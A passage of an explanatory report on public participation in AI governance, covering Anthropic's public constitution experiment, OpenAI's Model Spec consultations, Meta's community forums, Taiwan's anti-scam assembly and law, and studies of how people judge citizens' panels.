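Anthropic trains its models partly on a list of principles, which it calls a constitution. During training, a model compares possible answers to a question and picks the one that better fits a principle. Those choices teach the finished model which kinds of answer to give. Anthropic's staff had written Claude's constitution themselves, drawing on sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

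For the public version, a survey company recruited 1,002 adults who roughly matched the US population in age, gender, income and region. The organisers excluded people with no familiarity with generative AI because a trial run without this filter had produced poor data. Participants used a modified version of Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They started from 21 examples, wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

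The organisers then produced the constitution in four steps:

1. They removed statements that were duplicates, offensive, irrelevant or impossible to understand, which left 275.
2. They used software to sort participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, and gave each statement a score by multiplying the shares of the two groups that agreed with it.
3. They kept the statements with the highest scores until they had 95 different ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. The lowest score that qualified was 0.723.
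4. They merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

Multiplying the shares favours statements that both groups like. Suppose, with invented figures, that 99% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller one agree with a statement. Its score is 0.99 × 0.70 = 0.69, so it fails. A statement that 86% of each group supports scores 0.74 and passes. Yet the first statement has more support overall, about 89% of participants compared with 86%, because nearly two-thirds of participants were in the larger group.

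*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal analysis, warns that the process still involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring reduces this problem for the smaller group, but not for a minority too small to form its own group. If 3% of participants had strongly objected to a statement, their votes would hardly have changed its score.

About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on making answers accessible, including to people with disabilities, and more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid.

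Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The table compares them.

| Test | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language and general knowledge, correct answers | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics, correct answers | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, as rated by people (Elo points) | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, as rated by people (Elo points) | 0 | 22 |

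Elo points measure how often one competitor would be expected to beat another. A gap of 22 points means that people preferred Anthropic's version for harmlessness in about 53 of 100 comparisons, a difference that was only just statistically significant. The public's model showed less bias in all nine categories of a social bias test, including disability.

The public's model also reflected Americans' political opinions less well than Anthropic's model did, by two or three percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public's model more often declined to give political opinions, which fits the public's request for an impartial chatbot.

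The experiment is good evidence that a company can train a model on the public's principles without making it less capable. It is weaker evidence that the model did what people wanted, because Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure whether a model follows its constitution. They also made many choices that could have changed the result, such as where to set the cut-off.

Anthropic kept the final decision, and the public's model remained a research project. But in 2024 Anthropic took one principle from this research, about respect for disability rights, and added it to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

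The participants could influence only how a chatbot talks. The organisers removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because changing a constitution can't give a model the means to report anything. By the same logic, the process had no place for a proposal that Anthropic build its next model more slowly.

### OpenAI's grants and its Model Spec

OpenAI began in May 2023 by offering outside teams ten grants of $100,000 to experiment with "democratic inputs to AI", and nearly 1,000 teams applied. One winner asked about 500 Americans how a chatbot should answer divisive questions, such as a request for advice about abortion. OpenAI had said from the start that the results would not bind it. The grants produced methods and software, and in early 2024 OpenAI set up a team to continue the work.

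That work led to a larger consultation on the Model Spec, the document in which OpenAI describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's February update, *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), also described pilot studies with about 1,000 people. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) presented the main results that August.

OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people who could read English, living in 19 countries, with about a third in the United States. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 requests that someone might make to a chatbot, and explained each ranking. They did this without reading the Model Spec. OpenAI had chosen requests on which people could reasonably disagree.

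A separate AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and its rankings matched people's about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure may exaggerate how well the Model Spec matches public opinion, because OpenAI had trained the ranking model on human preference data. The model could have predicted what people would like even where the Model Spec was vague.

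OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into new rules. In one, an AI model proposed changes and tested whether they brought the rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the answers and proposed changes, and an AI model checked whether people's written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed, for example, something the automated method had missed: that people would want a chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent.

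OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted some, postponed others and rejected others "based on principle or feasibility". The reviewers considered dangers that participants had not been asked about, such as whether a more permissive rule would make mass manipulation easier. That is a sensible reason to overrule people who had judged one answer at a time, but OpenAI could have explained the danger to the participants and asked them again. It also did not check the final proposals with them.

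Public input also had the least influence on the rules with the highest stakes. OpenAI said it was less likely to accept changes to rules that ranked higher in the Model Spec. The top rules, which OpenAI's customers can't override, include its strictest limits on dangerous help. A company has good reason not to let a survey of 1,000 people loosen a rule about biological weapons, but the same policy would also make it harder for the public to tighten one.

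OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as a way "to help keep humanity in control" of how people use AI. So far the process has been advisory, with OpenAI choosing the questions, interpreting the answers and deciding which to act on. The company listed legitimacy among the limitations, since people may find it hard to understand a process with so many automated parts.

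### Meta's Community Forums

Meta's consultations gave people more time to think. In October 2023 it held a Community Forum on AI chatbots with 1,545 people from four countries, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*. The lab used deliberative polling, in which a sample of the population answers a survey, discusses the subject in small groups, questions experts and then answers the survey again. The change between the two surveys shows how learning and discussion affected people's views.

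Participants in Meta's forum discussed which principles should guide chatbots. Most thought a chatbot should be able to use past conversations to improve its answers, and could behave like a human, as long as users knew about it. Meta probably wanted to do both anyway, so these results are a poor test of whether the forum influenced the company. A better test would be how Meta responded if a majority supported something that would cost it money, such as a ban on advertising in chatbots.

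Participants in a second forum on AI, in October 2024, considered how AI agents should personalise what they do for people and how people and agents should interact (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*).

Meta receives the survey results and the main themes of the discussions and works with its teams "to inform product and policy decisions", but it doesn't promise to adopt anything. A Meta employee told Democracy Technologies that "the commitment is very real", but that the company was still working out how best to bring democratic input into its system.

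Stanford publishes the forums' results, which makes it harder for Meta to hide an answer it dislikes. In *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (Broxmeyer, 2024), Meta's governance director says this openness also benefits other companies and governments, who can use the findings too. To show that the forums had changed something, Meta would have to publish its plans from before the forums as well as what it did afterwards.

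### Taiwan's assembly and the law on scam advertising

Taiwan has the strongest claim to have turned public participation on AI into law. By early 2024, fraudsters were using AI to make advertisements in which celebrities such as Jensen Huang, the Taiwanese-born head of Nvidia, seemed to recommend fake investments.

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs joined the Collective Intelligence Project's "Alignment Assemblies" programme in 2023 and held workshops on AI in Taipei and Tainan, according to the ministry's *The moda hosts online citizens’ deliberative assembly for utilizing AI*. On 23 March 2024 it held a larger assembly online, with Stanford's help. The ministry's official account of that assembly is *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*.

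The ministry sent 200,000 text messages to randomly selected people and got 1,760 valid replies. From these it selected a sample that matched the country in gender, age and region, and 447 people took part. They spent an afternoon in 44 small groups, 12 of them for people in digital jobs, and questioned a panel of experts. They discussed how large platforms should use AI to keep information trustworthy, and whether the companies or the government should take charge.

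Discussion made people more cautious about several proposals. The table shows the share who agreed with each.

| Proposal | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms must disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content | 83.1% | 55.6% |
| The government should suspend AI systems that break information standards | 90.4% | 83.5% |
| The government should impose substantial fines on platforms that misuse AI | 89.9% | 85.5% |
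| Platforms should bear the main responsibility | 88.5% | 85.3% |
| The government should bear the main responsibility | 87.2% | 86.2% |

An ordinary poll would miss changes like the large fall in support for disclosing algorithms. People may have learned that fraudsters could use the details to avoid detection, though the ministry doesn't give their reasons. The last two rows are less useful to a legislator because at least 71% of participants must have agreed with both statements, even though two parties can't each have the main responsibility.

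Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time, credits the assembly with much more specific ideas. *Cyber Ambassador Taiwan*, Tang's website, lists three: label unsigned advertisements as probable scams, make platforms liable for losses from deepfakes that users did not ask to see, and slow the services of companies that refuse to comply. In Tang's account, more than 85% of the participants were happy with the package and the rest could accept it.

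In April the ministry met large technology companies, which Tang says found the proposals expensive but feasible. In May the government sent the legislature a bill. Taipei Times (2024) reported that the proposals required foreign platforms to register, appoint a legal representative, name their advertising clients and remove scams or face heavy fines. The Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act came into force on 31 July 2024, according to *Taiwan*, a guide by the law firm Baker McKenzie. That September the ministry named four foreign platforms that had to comply with the rules on online advertising. Facebook was later fined nearly NT$20 million, or roughly US$600,000.

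It is harder to show that the assembly caused the law. In its report, the ministry says only that the opinions it collected "correspond to" the draft. Its survey results cover fines, suspensions and labels, but not the three ideas as Tang describes them. Much of the act must have come from elsewhere, because it places duties on banks, telephone companies and online games, none of which were on the assembly's agenda.

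Some evidence does support Tang. In a conversation four days after the assembly, published on archive.tw (2024), Tang linked the assembly to paid messages on public display screens, well before the bill reached the legislature. The assembly probably helped a minister who already wanted to act, by showing that a cross-section of the public would support strict rules for platforms. Comparing drafts of the bill from before and after 23 March would show whether the assembly also supplied the ideas.

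Tang says that advertisements impersonating people fell by more than 94% within 12 months, but it is hard to tell how much of this was due to the law, because the government was also fighting fraud in other ways. *Competing in the Cognitive Domain*, published by the US defence studies centre DKI APCSS, describes a campaign across several agencies that included new detection software and a website for reporting scams. Suspicious bank accounts fell from 150,000 to fewer than 1,000 by mid-2025, a drop that advertising rules alone could hardly have caused.

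Fraudsters still try to run scam advertisements in Taiwan. Meta removed 10.9 million there between March 2024 and mid-July 2026, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs (2026). This could mean that platforms now catch scams they used to ignore, which was the law's purpose.

The assembly was also less representative than Tang's description of it as a miniature of the country suggests. Fewer than one in 100 of the people who received the text message gave a valid reply, and 88% of the participants had at least a college education. People who had lost their savings to a fake advertisement and no longer trusted messages from strangers would have been unlikely to reply.

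### Panels without a decision to make

In Belgium and Britain, citizens discussed AI more broadly, but they had no particular decision to influence. Belgium's government convened a panel of 60 randomly selected people while it held the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union. They met over three weekends between February and April 2024 and wrote recommendations on how the EU should approach AI. The EU's institutions had agreed on the main terms of the AI Act the previous December, so the panel was too late to shape the most important European law on AI.

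Connected by Data, a non-profit that campaigns for public influence over technology, ran the UK's People's Panel on AI in London during the week of the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety in November 2023. The panel's 11 randomly selected members attended public events about AI, questioned experts and wrote recommendations, including a global body to govern AI and a larger role for citizens in British policy. The government had not commissioned the panel and had no duty to reply. Eleven people can't statistically represent a country of 68 million, but they can show how ordinary people reason about AI once they have had time to study it.

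Since 2024, the Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues have regularly surveyed about 1,000 people from dozens of countries on their hopes and fears about AI. Participants respond online and vote on each other's answers, and the group publishes the data openly. Repeating the survey helps track changes in opinion, and including people in Asia, Africa and Latin America fills a gap left by American and European polls. But participants need internet access and some interest in online surveys, and no company or government has to act on the results.

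| Exercise | People | Binding force | Final decision | Documented effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | 1,002 | Advice | Anthropic | A research model, and one principle in Claude 3's constitution |
| Democratic Inputs grants, 2023 | Ten teams, each with its own participants | None | OpenAI | New methods and a team at OpenAI |
| Collective alignment, 2025 | About 1,000 | Advice | OpenAI | Some changes to the Model Spec |
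| Meta's forum on chatbots, 2023 | 1,545 | Advice | Meta | Results passed to Meta's product and policy teams |
| Taiwan's assembly, 2024 | 447 | Advice | Taiwan's legislature | A law that partly matches participants' views |
| Belgium's citizens' panel, 2024 | 60 | Advice | Belgian government and EU institutions | Published recommendations |
| UK People's Panel, 2023 | 11 | None | UK government | Published recommendations |
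| Global Dialogues, since 2024 | About 1,000 each time | None | No decision attached | Public data |

None of these exercises got beyond advice, level 1 on Ovadya and colleagues' scale of 0 to 5. Taiwan's probably had the largest effect, although it had no more formal power than Meta's. A minister wanted to use the results, a legislature was ready to act, and voters could see the harm on their phones.

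None of the exercises gave citizens authority over how much catastrophic risk to accept or how fast to develop AI. Companies would find those decisions harder to hand over, because they give up far more by letting citizens delay a model than by letting them make it more polite.

### Whether people outside the room accept the result

Few of the people affected by a citizens' panel take part in it. Among those who attended Taiwan's assembly in March 2024, trust in the digital ministry rose 9 points to 68%. But they had spent an afternoon being listened to, and the gain may not extend to the roughly 23 million Taiwanese who did not attend and could only hear about it.

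Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022), in *Scaling Up?*, tested how people react to a panel they took no part in. They chose Ireland, where several well-known citizens' assemblies had made such panels familiar. In December 2020 and January 2021 they asked 1,309 people whether the country should introduce a basic income of €200 a week for every adult. Each person then read an imaginary account of how Ireland had decided the question.

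The decision always went against what the participant wanted, because people who get their way tend to accept almost any procedure. In some versions, parliament or a referendum decided without a citizens' assembly. In others, an assembly first made a recommendation, which the final decision either followed or rejected. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how fair the process was and how willing they were to accept the result.

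| Change in the process | Fairness (points out of 10) | Willingness to accept the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Adding an assembly whose advice prevails | +0.96 | +0.58 |
| Adding an assembly whose advice is rejected | +0.45 | +0.14 (not significant) |
| Holding a referendum instead of a vote in parliament | +1.49 | +1.17 |

Without an assembly, people whose side lost in parliament rated the fairness of the process at about 4.8 and their willingness to accept the decision at about 5.6. An assembly whose advice prevailed raised both ratings noticeably, though much less than a referendum did. An assembly whose advice was rejected made the process seem a little fairer but did not measurably increase people's willingness to accept the outcome.

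This is a problem for advisory panels, because governments often reject their advice. Germann and colleagues point to France, where the government rejected 53% of the recommendations from a citizens' convention on climate change and weakened or otherwise modified another 37%. AI companies' public participation exercises carry the same risk, since OpenAI openly set aside some of the public's preferences.

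Rejecting a panel's advice may leave a government worse off than if it had never asked. *Can the use of minipublics backfire?* (Van Dijk and Lefevere, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,102 people in Belgium in which ignoring a panel lowered political support. Germann and colleagues found no such harm in Ireland, where people read about only one rejected recommendation. The difference may come from the country, the subject or what people rated. In both experiments, most of the benefit depended on following the advice.

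In Ireland, the benefit appeared almost entirely among people with little trust in politicians. Those with more trust rated the process about the same with or without an assembly. That is encouraging for AI, where distrust is widespread, but the experiment concerned an assembly that advised an elected parliament. People who distrust OpenAI might expect it to choose convenient questions or friendly experts, so a panel run by OpenAI might do little for its standing. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with an AI company in parliament's place.

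Who is on the panel also matters. Van Dijk, Pow and Marien report in *How minipublics can help democracy* that outsiders are more likely to support a panel and its conclusions when they see its members as people like themselves. In another Irish experiment, overrepresenting university graduates on a panel by 5 percentage points cut the gain in perceived fairness by about half. Taiwan's assembly would probably have had the same problem if the public had known about its members' education.

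### Experts, juries and algorithms

People may prefer experts to ordinary citizens when a decision seems to need special knowledge. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) compared the two on decisions about whether to remove social media posts.

Researchers showed 93 American Facebook users real posts that might break the company's rules on violence, hate speech or misinformation. They had chosen most of the posts because people disagreed about them. Each participant saw four decisions, supposedly one each from a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts and a jury of Facebook users, but the researchers had decided at random whether each post stayed up. Participants then answered five questions, including whether the decision-maker was fair and whether it should have the authority to decide. The researchers combined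 the answers into a score with a range of 20 points.

Pan and colleagues expected juries to score highest because they are both independent and democratic. But expert panels scored 1.7 points higher than juries and 1.8 points higher than algorithms. Expert panels also scored about one point higher than contractors, though that difference could have been due to chance. At the end, participants also named the process they trusted most and the one they thought most impartial.

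| Process | Most trustworthy | Most impartial |
|---|---|---|
| Panel of experts | 41% | 28% |
| Algorithm | 30% | 51% |
| Jury of users | 28% | 18% |
| Paid contractor | 14% | 9% |

Half of the participants thought the algorithm was the most impartial option, but far fewer trusted it most, and many doubted that it could understand context. Their main worry about juries was that jurors would follow their own opinions. Some disliked the random selection of jurors, which supporters of mini-publics see as a strength, and one complained that jurors "could be just about anybody".

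Whether people agreed with the decision mattered much more than who had made it. The score differed by about 7.4 points between those who most disagreed with the outcome and those who most agreed, more than four times the gap between experts and juries. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment on AI regulation, a rule's purpose also mattered more to people than who made it.

Pan and colleagues' sample was small, and they described the juries and experts only briefly, so participants had to imagine how either would work. Deciding whether to remove a Facebook post also takes a minute, whereas a citizens' assembly on AI might spend weeks hearing evidence. Even so, the preference for experts fits Navigator Research's finding that Americans trust independent experts more than any other group to regulate AI.

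The Irish result does not contradict this, since people could easily hold both preferences. In Germann and colleagues' study, citizens supplemented an existing parliament, while in Pan and colleagues' study they competed with experts for the same job.

People seem reluctant to let citizens make the final decision. Bächtiger, in *Empowered Minipublics for Democratic Renewal*, reports identical experiments in the United States, Ireland and Finland in which people compared different designs for a citizens' panel. Participants found the panels moderately attractive, but in all three countries they were very reluctant to give them real power. They preferred large panels and wanted a large majority behind any recommendation. Support for more powerful panels was stronger among people who distrusted politicians but trusted other citizens.

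Many people want panels to remain advisory, although a panel does little for a decision's legitimacy when decision-makers reject its advice. One possible compromise is to keep the advice non-binding but make it harder to ignore. For example, if four-fifths of a panel of several hundred people asked OpenAI to delay a model until an outside evaluator had tested it, a law could require the company either to wait or to publish its reasons for refusing and defend them before a regulator.
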